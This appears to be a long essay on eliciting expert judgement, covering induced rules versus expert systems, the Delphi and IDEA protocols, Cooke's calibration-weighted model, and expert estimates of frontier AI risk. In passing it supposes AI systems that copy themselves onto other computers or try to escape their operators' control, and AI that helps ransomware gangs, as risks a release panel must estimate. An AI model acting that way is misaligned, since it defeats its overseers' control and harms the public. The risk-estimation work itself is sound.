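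The difference has at least two other explanations. If outside testing and limited access usually occurred together, as in the ten reviews, the regression may attribute the effect of one to the other. If 95 of the hundred systems had outside testing, that feature can explain only a few decisions, so its fitted weight could be small even if she held every system that lacked it. A stated weight of this kind describes what she would do across all the cases she can imagine, while a fitted weight depends on which cases she happened to get.

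Ben-David and Mandel's design avoids both problems because they chose the lecturers' ratings at random, so every feature varied a good deal and the features were correlated only by chance. An analyst could randomize the features of invented release files in the same way, although some of the combinations would look absurd to the panel. If the member's stated weights still failed to predict her decisions, lack of insight would be a much better explanation.

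Even then, a good prediction would not prove that the weights were hers. Different weights often lead to the same verdicts, which helps explain why the random-weight formulas Dawes described could do so well. The two sets of weights above would disagree mostly about systems that passed the danger test but had neither safeguard, so showing her those files would help most in telling the two sets apart.

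An analyst can choose such cases deliberately. *Problems of decision rule elicitation in a classification task* (Mechitov, Moshkovich and Olson, 1994) distinguishes between asking people for their rules and asking them to classify cases. People need to classify fewer cases if a better case never gets a worse verdict. For instance, if a student calls a lecturer with 3 on every rating "good", the analyst can assume that any lecturer with at least 3 on every rating is at least "good", so one answer sets a minimum grade for fifteen other possible lecturers. This assumption seems safe for lecturers, but it would be wrong for the panel member who becomes suspicious when a system refuses every dangerous request on the standard test.

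*Structure of the Expert Knowledge* (Larichev, 1995) reports experiments on differential diagnosis, deciding which of several similar diseases a patient has, with doctors instead of students as subjects. The doctors consistently applied a small number of fairly simple rules but could not put them into words. This is stronger evidence of tacit knowledge than the lecturer study, because the subjects were real experts and the rules were too simple for length to explain the difficulty. It also counts against Michie's view that complex skills are the hardest to put into words, because the doctors had trouble stating fairly simple rules.

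### When the yardstick decides the winner

Induced rules do not always perform better. Ben-David and Frank cite three earlier studies besides the soybean one. In 1992, Creecy and colleagues found that a program that looked up similar past cases was clearly more accurate than an expert system in use at the US Census Bureau. Daren and colleagues reported in 2005 that a neural network beat an expert system at judging the quality of microarrays, a tool for genetic tests. But in a 1989 paper on medical diagnosis, Musen reported that an expert system did better than traditional statistical methods.

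Ben-David and Frank then ran a much larger comparison. One of Israel's leading financial institutions had an expert system that rated applicants for consumer loans. Building it had taken several months and about two person-years of expensive work. The researchers had 390 of its ratings, on a ten-grade scale, along with what they call the correct ones. They tried 36 learning programs on the same loans and left all the settings at their defaults, as an inexperienced user might. Each program learned from nine-tenths of the loans and rated the remaining tenth. They repeated this ten times, so that each program rated every loan once.

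The expert system gave exactly the right grade for 43.3 per cent of the loans, which put it 21st out of 37. The best program scored 48.7 per cent, but with only 390 loans, none of the 20 programs that finished ahead of the expert system had a statistically significant lead.

Ben-David and Frank then ranked the methods again by kappa, a score that allows for chance agreement. The expert system rose from 21st to third, because some programs had done well earlier by mostly giving common grades. One of them used a single question about each applicant and could give hardly any of the ten grades, yet it was right 47.7 per cent of the time. Its kappa was only 0.27, against 0.31 for the expert system. These figures imply that the single-question program would have matched about 29 per cent of the grades by chance, and the expert system about 18 per cent. The expert system evidently gave unusual grades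 more often, which matters for safety because the unusual verdict is often the important one.

The learning programs did better on a third measure, the average size of the error when the grades are treated as numbers. The expert system came 14th out of 20, and seven programs were significantly better in a one-sided test. Ben-David and Frank trust this result less, because the grades only put applicants in order and the distances between them mean little. Their objection is reasonable, but counting exact matches has the opposite fault. It treats a rating that is one grade out as no better than one that is five grades out, and a lender would care about the difference. The fairest reading is probably a draw with a slight lean towards the learning programs.

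A draw is quite a good result for programs that took a few days to run. However, the institution could not have used them at the start, because it only collected suitable records, those of the 390 loans, while it was building and testing the expert system. Its experts also trusted rules they had written more than rules from a program they could not control. The paper doesn't explain who decided which ratings were correct, so it is unclear whether the test measured accuracy about borrowers or agreement with loan officers.

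### Guidance for new maths tutors

More recently, Cho and colleagues made the comparison using language models. They used a collection of excerpts from online maths lessons with children in the first five years of school. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and is paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have written instead. The researchers who assembled the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors and drawn up a three-step framework. The tutor identifies the type of error, picks a strategy, and identifies the purpose of that strategy, choosing from a list of options at each step.

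Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these excerpts to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and asked it to work out how the expert teachers think. It produced eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. The researchers then tested this guidance against the interview framework in two ways.

In the first test, GPT-4o wrote replies to 122 new mistakes, using guidance from either the interviews or the record. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they sounded. Replies based on the record scored 0.25 points higher on average than those based on the interviews. In the second test, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths wrote replies after reading some guidance or none. Those without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts on usefulness and caring. The interview framework reduced the gap to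 0.43 points. Guidance from the record closed it, and people who read that guidance scored 0.52 points higher than those who read the interview framework.

Both differences are statistically significant, and the paper's title claims that language models can explain experts better than experts themselves, but the detailed results are less impressive. In the first test, the record-based replies were 0.45 points more caring, but their 0.17-point gain in usefulness could have been chance. In the second, they were 0.82 points more caring, again with no significant difference in usefulness. Cho and colleagues point out that the interview framework had no separate step for caring and included encouraging the child only as one option in a long list. The guidance from the record was for tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies written with it opened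 with something like "Good try".

That could still be a real case of tacit knowledge, since expert teachers may praise children so automatically that they forget to mention it. But advice to be encouraging is easy to find elsewhere. Cho and colleagues also tried two sets of general teaching tips from American college websites, and replies based on these scored about as well overall as those based on the record. The record-based replies scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, but lower on caring. When the researchers let GPT-4o search all 420 available excerpts, the resulting guidance scored higher overall than both sets of tips. So the record contained something about teaching maths that general advice lacks, although it didn't give a clear advantage in usefulness over the interviews.

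The two methods' guidance differed in form as well as source. The interview framework is a set of menus, while GPT-4o wrote instructions, which are easier to follow. Two further comparisons help separate the effects of form and source. When the researchers made GPT-4o condense what it had learned from the record into three steps, its lead over the interviews shrank to 0.15 in the first test and was no longer significant, and it disappeared in the second. When GPT-4o wrote nine steps of advice without seeing any excerpts, they did about as well as the interview framework in both tests. GPT-4o therefore needed both the record and detailed instructions to beat the interviews.

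A more basic problem is that the scores may not measure expertise. The expert teachers' own replies scored 0.68 points below GPT-4o's record-based replies, and almost the same as GPT-4o's replies without any guidance. Either an unguided language model already teaches as well as these experts, or the scores reflect something else, such as a warm tone and complete sentences. As a check, eight human tutors rated a sample of 40 replies. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54), the quality that matters most, than on caring (0.79). No children took part in the experiment, so it did not test whether the replies helped anyone learn.

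Cho and colleagues repeated the first test with other models. The main result held when Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, did the scoring, and when two of Anthropic's Claude models from 2025 did everything from writing the guidance to scoring the replies. However, with the two Claude models, guidance written with the record did not differ significantly from guidance written without it. The 320 excerpts seem to have added little to what those models had already learned about teaching. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, the result reversed, and the interview framework beat everything the model had learned from the record.

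None of these tests measures fidelity, meaning how well the guidance explains what the experts do. Measuring it would require using the guidance to predict what the experts wrote to children whose excerpts the model had not seen. Guidance that produces higher scores than the experts' own replies may be good advice, but it can hardly be an exact description of what they do. The study is decent evidence that a language model can cheaply turn old conversations into useful instructions for beginners, but weak evidence that the four tutors could not explain their work, since the framework may have left out much of what they said.

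### What the tasks had in common

The main results look like this.

| Study | Test | Rules or guidance from experts | Learned from cases | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean disease (Michalski and colleagues) | 340 plants, right disease first | 71.8% | 97.6% | Pathologists' diagnoses |
| Grading lecturers (Ben-David and Mandel) | About 30 lecturers for each of 14 students, mean squared error (lower is better) | 1.27 | 0.53 for regression, 0.32 for neural networks | The student's own grades |
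| Credit scoring (Ben-David and Frank) | 390 loans, exact grade | 43.3% | 48.7% for the best of 36 programs, not significant | Ratings of unexplained origin |
| Credit scoring, allowing for chance | The same loans, kappa | 0.31 | 0.33 for the best program, not significant | The same |
| Replies by a language model (Cho and colleagues) | 122 mistakes, points gained over no guidance | 0.47 | 0.72 | A language model's scores |
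| Replies by novices (Cho and colleagues) | 456 people, points behind the experts | 0.43 | −0.09 | A language model's scores |

Learning from cases did better in every row of the table, though in the credit study the difference could be due to chance. The margin was largest where the methods were scored on agreement with human judgements and the experts had to write their rules in a fixed form. The students' rules were first drafts, whereas the credit-scoring system took months to build, during which its developers collected the loans used to test it. No learning program beat that system significantly on either measure. Learning from cases may therefore have a smaller advantage over a good series of interviews than over a single round.

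All of the tasks also favored induction. They had hundreds of cases, except for the students' task, which had about 65 training cases but only four features. The test cases came from the same source as the training cases, so a soybean disease looked the same in both. Someone had also supplied an answer for every case, whereas a release panel would never learn the answer for the cases it held back.

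None of the tasks was a safety decision, and none of the measures weighted mistakes by the harm they would do. PLANT/ds's score dropped as much for confusing two harmless leaf spots as it would have for missing a disease that could wipe out the crop.

The soybean researchers also made their task easier by leaving out some diseases. According to Bloedorn and Edwards, the public files contain 19 diseases, but the published experiment used only 15. The four missing diseases had 17 training cases between them, roughly four each, while the other fifteen averaged 19. Induction would have had very little data on those four. A pathologist who had seen each of them only a few times might still have known what to look for, from textbooks or from an understanding of how the disease attacks the plant, but the experiment did not test this.

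## Testing expert judgement about events that have not happened

A plant pathologist who has examined hundreds of diseased soybeans has had many chances to learn from her mistakes, but nobody has had that practice with a disaster that has never happened. A company should ask whether its experts know anything worth recording about the danger before it decides whether to interview them or study their past decisions.

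### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how it goes wrong. When they examined their differences, they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that a professional's intuition deserves trust only in a regular environment, where things she can observe reliably indicate what will happen next. She must also have had a proper chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

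A neonatal nurse works in a regular environment and has the chance to learn from it. Babies who are developing an infection show early signs, and she soon finds out whether she was right to worry. Long-range political forecasters lack a regular environment. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged. The building may behave quite predictably, but the firefighters have never had a chance to learn how it behaves.

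Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In the early twentieth century, one doctor often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his own predictions come true. A release panel faces a milder version of this problem. A system it holds back never harms the public, and the panel may take this as confirmation that holding it back was wise.

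Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Many of the experts Klein studied, however, could tell when a situation was unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein accept that real experts can often do this, but doubt that people can tell which of their own intuitions are correct. By that reasoning, a panel member who says "I have never seen a system do this" deserves more trust than one who says "I'm fairly sure it's harmless."

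An expert can also be skilled at one part of her job and not at another. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail, and auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but develops only under particular conditions.

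Those conditions are missing for a risk without precedent, so an interview and a decision record may both accurately record a guess. Suppose the panel has assumed, without much evidence, that a system able to copy itself onto other computers has only a 2 per cent chance of doing so. An interviewer would write down "2 per cent". An analyst would find that the panel released all three systems with this ability, and would infer a rule to release the next one. Somebody might take the agreement between the interview and the rule as confirmation, although both came from the same assumption.

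These conditions apply to intuition, which comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. An engineer can calculate the load that would break a new kind of bridge without having seen one break. Experts can therefore make useful judgements about an unprecedented event, but those judgements will be only as good as the theory they reason from. If experts also lack a well-tested theory, it is hard to see what a precise estimate could be based on.

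### Delphi and IDEA

Structured elicitation can prevent some avoidable errors when experts turn what they know into a number, but it cannot supply the experience they lack. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the first attempt to standardise the process to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The commission opened the process to scientific review and documented how it had consulted its experts. It also found large differences of opinion among them, which raised the question of whom to believe.

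The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other without arguing face to face. Suppose a facilitator asks five panel members how likely it is that criminals will use a new system to break into a bank within a year. They answer separately and give reasons, and their estimates are 1, 2, 2, 5 and 30 per cent. The facilitator sends everyone all five answers and the reasons, usually without names. The member who said 30 has noticed an easy way around the safeguards, so in the next round the others raise their estimates to 8, 10, 10 and 12 per cent, while that member goes down to 25. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator can average their final estimates.

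In this case the method spread information that only one person had. But she might have given in to the majority instead, so that the second round produced 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 per cent. Those answers would agree much more closely but would probably be worse estimates. Colson and Cooke note that methods relying on interaction between experts can fail to overcome troublesome group dynamics.

The IDEA protocol keeps the discussion but does not require the experts to agree. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) presents the protocol as a combination of the most valuable steps from older ones. The facilitator recruits a diverse group. Each expert investigates the question, makes sure she understands it, and privately gives a best estimate and a range. The experts then see how their answers compare and discuss the differences with the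 facilitator's help. After the discussion, each expert privately makes a second estimate, which may be the same as her first. An analyst aggregates the second estimates, often by simple averaging.

Experts usually answer each question in three or four steps. In the four-step version, a panel member estimating how many reports of serious misuse a system will attract in its first year might give a lowest plausible figure of 10, a highest of 60 and a best estimate of 20. She might then say she is 60 per cent sure that the truth lies within her range. Another member might be 80 per cent sure of his, so the analyst stretches both ranges to a common level, such as 90 per cent. Her range grows by a factor of 90/60, or 1.5, on each side of the best estimate, becoming 5 to 80. The stretching is only a convention, and the expert should have a chance to object to the result.

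The order of the steps matters because people's later answers tend to move towards the first number they think about. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group whether it costs more or less than $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, their answers can be expected to differ by about $35,000. Similarly, an expert who starts with her best estimate may choose limits too close to it. If she hears a senior colleague's figure first, she may never form her own estimate.

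For the discussion, a facilitator could use the "premortem", a technique of Klein's that Kahneman also favours. The members of a project team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each has two minutes to write down why. The facilitator then asks everyone for a reason, starting with the leader. This makes it easier to voice doubts that people tend to suppress once an organisation has committed to a plan.

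A panel could follow all of this advice and still be wrong. The procedures make the final figure more likely to reflect what the experts think after hearing each other's evidence, but neither Delphi nor IDEA in this basic form tests whether the experts are good at estimating.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, added such a test. In his "classical model", which he and two colleagues proposed in 1988, experts answer both the target questions and calibration questions. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analysts either know them or will learn them during the study.

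For every question, the expert gives three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance of being below the middle one, and a 95 per cent chance of being below the highest. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, the true values should fall into the four intervals 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The table shows three invented experts who each answered ten questions.

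| | Below the 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% point | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Expert A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Expert B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

To calculate the score, the analyst measures how far the observed shares (s) are from the expected ones (p), using the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals. For expert A this is

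0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.531

The analyst multiplies the result by twice the number of questions, which gives 10.6. If an expert's probabilities were exactly right, this figure would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom and reach 10.6 or more only 1.4 per cent of the time. Expert A's calibration score is therefore 0.014. Expert B's figure is 1.5, which an expert with exactly right probabilities would reach or exceed 68 per cent of the time, so expert B scores 0.68. With only ten questions, the chi-square distribution is a rough approximation, and even the closest possible match (1, 4, 4, 1) scores only 0.83.

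Expert A is overconfident. Half the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained nine in ten. Expert C's ranges contained all ten true values, but every one was below her middle estimate, so she consistently guessed too high. This bias does not show up in a count of how often the ranges contained the true value.

An expert can avoid being wrong by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the answers are. The information score compares the expert's numbers with a neutral background, which normally treats every value in a broad range as equally likely. If the background runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 10, 50 and 90 as her three numbers adds very little to it and scores 0.04. An expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.1), or 1.15.

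The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration and information scores to get the expert's weight. Suppose expert A's average information score is 1.8 and expert B's is 0.9, and the products are 0.025 for A and 0.61 for B. B then gets 96 per cent of the weight and A gets 4 per cent, even though A's answers were twice as informative. If A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a leak would spread beyond ten kilometres and B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance, the weighted answer is 6 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for a simple average. The analyst can also ignore every expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off, chosen to give the combined answers the best score.

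The method tests only accuracy. Colson and Cooke explain that nobody can check whether a stated probability matches what the expert believes, because the only way to find out is to ask her again.

### Whether the weights help

Colson and Cooke applied the test to experts from 33 studies between 2006 and 2015, and most did badly, though all were established in their fields. Only 87 of 320 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Asking them to pick the best among themselves would not have helped much. In a review of six panels, experts' ratings of each other correlated with experience and publications but not with performance on the questions. A company that gives the most weight to its most senior panel members may also be mistaking experience for accuracy.

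Weighting experts by their test scores does not necessarily give better answers. The weights will look good on the questions used to calculate them, so a fair test needs held-out questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) describe several early tests of this kind in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

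Cooke objected that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose two experts give a coin an 80 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they get equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50 per cent. If an analyst removes one tail, leaving an extra head in the record, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68 per cent. The analyst then tests that forecast on the tail she removed. The example uses a simpler kind of weight than the classical model does, but the bias is real. The example also shows how easily one question can move the weights, which is a problem for the method as well as the test.

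Colson and Cooke therefore held back a fifth of the questions. In a study with ten questions, they calculated the weights from eight, tested them on the other two, and averaged the results over all 45 ways of choosing the pair. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Holding back a fifth favoured performance weights slightly. When they averaged over every way of dividing the questions, performance weights scored higher in 23 studies, which is still unlikely to be chance.

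Performance weights typically scored 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on held-out questions. The remaining advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative, but their calibration score was only about three quarters of the equal-weight one. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, because the experts within one panel often differ by a factor of thousands. They also cite a larger analysis of older studies, in which the performance-weighted middle estimate was closer to the truth 74 per cent of the time.

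Whether narrower ranges are worth poorer calibration depends on the decision. Someone choosing a single figure for a budget will probably prefer the performance weights. A safety team that wants to avoid nasty surprises might prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges from equal weights. Multiplying the calibration and information scores assumes that doubling the information fully makes up for halving the calibration score, but that assumption is not a mathematical requirement, and a safety team can weigh the two differently.

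Another reason for caution is that in 15 of the 33 studies, one version of the weights relied entirely on a single expert. The evidence may favour this choice, but it usually consists of about ten questions, and a company that convened a panel of twelve may be uneasy about acting on one member's opinion. Independent replications would be particularly useful because Cooke invented the method. They would also have to resolve the inconsistent results that Colson and Cooke found when different researchers' programs analysed the same studies. However, Colson and Cooke quote a 2017 report by the US National Academies which concluded that performance weighting usually beats simple averaging.

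Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding", and finding good calibration questions is one of the harder parts. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, warns against treating any form of elicitation as a cheap alternative to research, and thinks people should use it only when even the best available research won't give them enough knowledge to decide in time. If the release panel could find out whether a safeguard works by testing it for a week, it should do that before asking twelve people for probabilities.

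Morgan also discusses when it makes sense to combine experts' estimates. Suppose half of a panel thinks a system cannot pursue goals of its own and puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, while the other half thinks it can and puts the risk at 20 per cent. The average is about 10 per cent, which nobody on the panel believes. It would be more useful to report both estimates and look for evidence about which half is right.

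### From test questions to the real one

Nuclear safety is one of the fields where analysts can find good calibration questions. In the early 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission had experts estimate how radioactive material would spread through the air after a reactor accident. The analysts had 23 calibration questions. Wind carries a harmless gas in much the same way as a radioactive one, so an expert's skill at predicting ordinary measurements should be a reasonable guide to her skill at predicting the accident. Even so, Colson and Cooke use the study to show that experts' weights shift as each question is removed, and they say that losing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. The final estimates were not tested against a real accident.

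Researchers ask experts because the answer is not available, so they can rarely check the target estimates. Both the favourable results and the critics' results come from using some calibration questions to predict performance on others of the same kind.

The questions used to test experts can be very different from the question researchers want answered, as in one study of the Great Lakes. According to Colson and Cooke, Rothlisberger and colleagues (2012) wanted to know how much damage foreign species had done after arriving in ships through the St Lawrence Seaway. They asked nine experts 13 calibration questions about the lakes in 2006, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed. Official reports later supplied the answers. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Combining their answers with equal weights gave a calibration score of 0.04,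 while weighting them by performance, which used only two of the nine experts, gave 0.93.

The target questions included how many fish people would have caught if ships had never brought in foreign species. The weighted answers put the typical loss at about $138 million a year, with a 5 per cent chance that the loss to sport fishing alone exceeded $800 million. But the two experts with good scores had shown only that they could estimate catches in the real lakes. They might have done this by following the fishing statistics closely, which would be little help in estimating catches in lakes without the foreign species. Other targets were forecasts for 2025, so somebody could now check at least those.

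Skill at answering one kind of question doesn't always carry over to another. According to Colson and Cooke, experts do no better than other people on general knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, and their scores on these don't predict their performance in their own field. Analysts therefore try to make the calibration questions as similar as possible to the event being judged. When that is a new kind of event, nobody knows which existing questions are similar to it.

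The release panel could still test its members on questions that will have answers within months, such as how many faults users will report or how the next version will score on a danger test. A member who does badly because her ranges are far too narrow will probably be overconfident about stranger questions too, which is a good reason to discount her estimates. A good score is a weaker reason to trust them, because it shows that she understands how systems have behaved so far and how uncertain to be about that, while whether a system will try to escape its operators' control may depend on things that don't appear in fault reports. Organisers of expert panels on AI catastrophe face the same difficulty, as does anyone asking about deliberate misuse. Colson and Cooke cite Morgan's warning that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave.

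Very small probabilities are even harder to test. From ten questions about 5 and 95 per cent points, analysts can learn almost nothing about whether an expert can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. To check that directly, they would need a long list of separate events to which she had given a one in a thousand chance. Even if the true chance were ten times as high, they would have to watch about three hundred of those events to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one happen.

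## What expert panels have said about frontier AI risk, and how it was checked

Since 2025, researchers have used structured elicitation on frontier AI in two different ways. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, split a few narrow kinds of attack into parts and asked a handful of specialists about each part. A larger team surveyed 272 people about 24 broad risks. Neither group could test its experts against a history of AI catastrophes, so both looked for other ways to check the answers.

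### From a benchmark score to an estimate of damage

Companies that build frontier AI systems mostly judge danger by capability. They set a threshold, such as a level of hacking skill, and promise extra safeguards once a system reaches it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that a capability is only a source of risk. They want to estimate the resulting harm, so that a company could say how much damage to expect each year from a system with a given test score.

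Their method starts from a specific scenario, such as criminal gangs that break into small companies and demand a ransom. The annual damage is the number of gangs, times the attacks each gang attempts in a year, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the cost of a successful attack. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split an attack into steps, such as getting into the network and running malicious code, and assume that the attacker has to complete them all. They first estimate every figure assuming that AI gives attackers no useful help. Experts then estimate how the figures would change if attackers had an AI system of a certain ability.

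The same group tried this in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They used tasks from two benchmarks to describe an AI system's ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

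A gang might have a 20 per cent chance of getting into a company's network without AI. The researchers pick five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they ask the expert to imagine a system that almost always solves that task and any easier one, but usually fails at anything harder, and to estimate how often a gang with full use of this system would get in. The expert answers with the four numbers required by the IDEA protocol. For the third task, she might give a best guess of 30 per cent, limits of 25 and 45 per cent, and 80 per cent confidence that the truth lies between them. She answers again after discussing the question with the other experts, and an analyst fits a curve to her final numbers.

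For a probability, this curve is a beta distribution, which cannot go below zero or above 100 per cent. A quantity such as the number of gangs has no natural ceiling, so the analyst uses a related curve with a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the lowest and highest values the curve allows. If the best guess is 120 gangs and the curve runs from 100 to 400, the mean is (100 + 480 + 400)/6, or about 163. The mean is well above the expert's best guess because she thinks there could be far more gangs.

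A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get a figure for annual damage. It does this many times and collects the results into a range.

Because the factors are multiplied together, modest changes in each can greatly change the total. Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The annual damage is $50 million. If AI raised these figures to 130 gangs, 30 attacks, 8 per cent and $600,000, the damage would be about $187 million, nearly four times as much, although no single factor doubled. Differences between experts' estimates compound in the same way. An expert who expects AI to raise all four factors by a fifth is predicting roughly twice the damage, while one who expects all four to double is predicting sixteen times as much.

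Splitting a scenario into steps gives experts easier questions and shows which step is holding attackers back, but it can exclude tacit knowledge. An expert who estimates how often a state's hackers get into a network can draw on everything she has seen, including methods she would never think to list. If the researchers ask her about three named methods instead, her answers leave out any others. Experts may also picture different attacks, so that their combined figures describe an attack none of them had in mind. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting when choosing the steps would add more error than it removes.

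The researchers also tested whether their expert reviewers would catch mistakes. Before sending a model to a cybersecurity expert, they falsified three of its twelve probabilities and the reasons for them. He objected to all three. More elicitation studies should try this, since a reviewer who approves everything is no use. But the test involved only one person, and the false figures were about attacks without AI, which he could check against past attacks. The same test would not work on estimates for a system that does not exist yet, because nobody knows the right figures.

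### How far nine security experts differed

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, the one about ransom attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors and five benchmark tasks, so each expert had to give up to 50 sets of estimates, with reasons, in each of two rounds. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion between the rounds. For the other eight models, the researchers used estimates from language models.

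The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities have an upper limit and quantities do not. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so it was greatest for the most capable systems, which are the ones a release panel would most want to ask about.

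Murray and colleagues then checked whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of her range and the distance of her best guess from the group's average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so at least one expert was about as confident when her guess was far from the average as when it was close. This could be overconfidence, or it could be justified, as it was for the panel member in the earlier Delphi example who had found an easy way around the safeguards. The researchers accept that the measure does not test calibration, since the whole group might be wrong.

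Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate was a third of the starting figure for a world without AI, which the expert seems to have ignored. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of difficulty. That expert may have been careless, or may believe that the factor doesn't depend on how good the AI is. A short follow-up interview would show which explanation is right.

A computer simulation combined the nine experts' estimates, and the average increase in damage was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. A few very high values can pull the average up this far. For example, if eight experts think AI would double the damage and the ninth thinks it would multiply it by thirty, the average is about a fivefold increase, and the ninth expert's reasons would be the most useful to read.

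The starting figures were uncertain too. Attackers publish little about themselves, and mostly about attacks that worked, while companies may hide an attack to protect their reputation. The record of cybercrime therefore has gaps like those in the release panel's archive. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that other experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is easier with an estimate of a hundred gangs than with a risk described only as "significant".

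### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a far broader but much less detailed study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons. Experts needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The survey was a Delphi study with three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

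For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Each expert did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks the experts rated most severe overall.

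| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval for the average) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

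The average was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and at least 5 per cent for all 24 even with pragmatic efforts.

The intervals in the table show uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual answers, so they make the experts look more united than they were. For dangerous capabilities, the width of the interval implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 14 percentage points if 34 people answered, or 31 points if 163 did. The average was 21.5 per cent, so many experts must have given answers far from it. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the extreme outcomes. Surveying more people would narrow the intervals, but it would not correct a mistake that most experts share.

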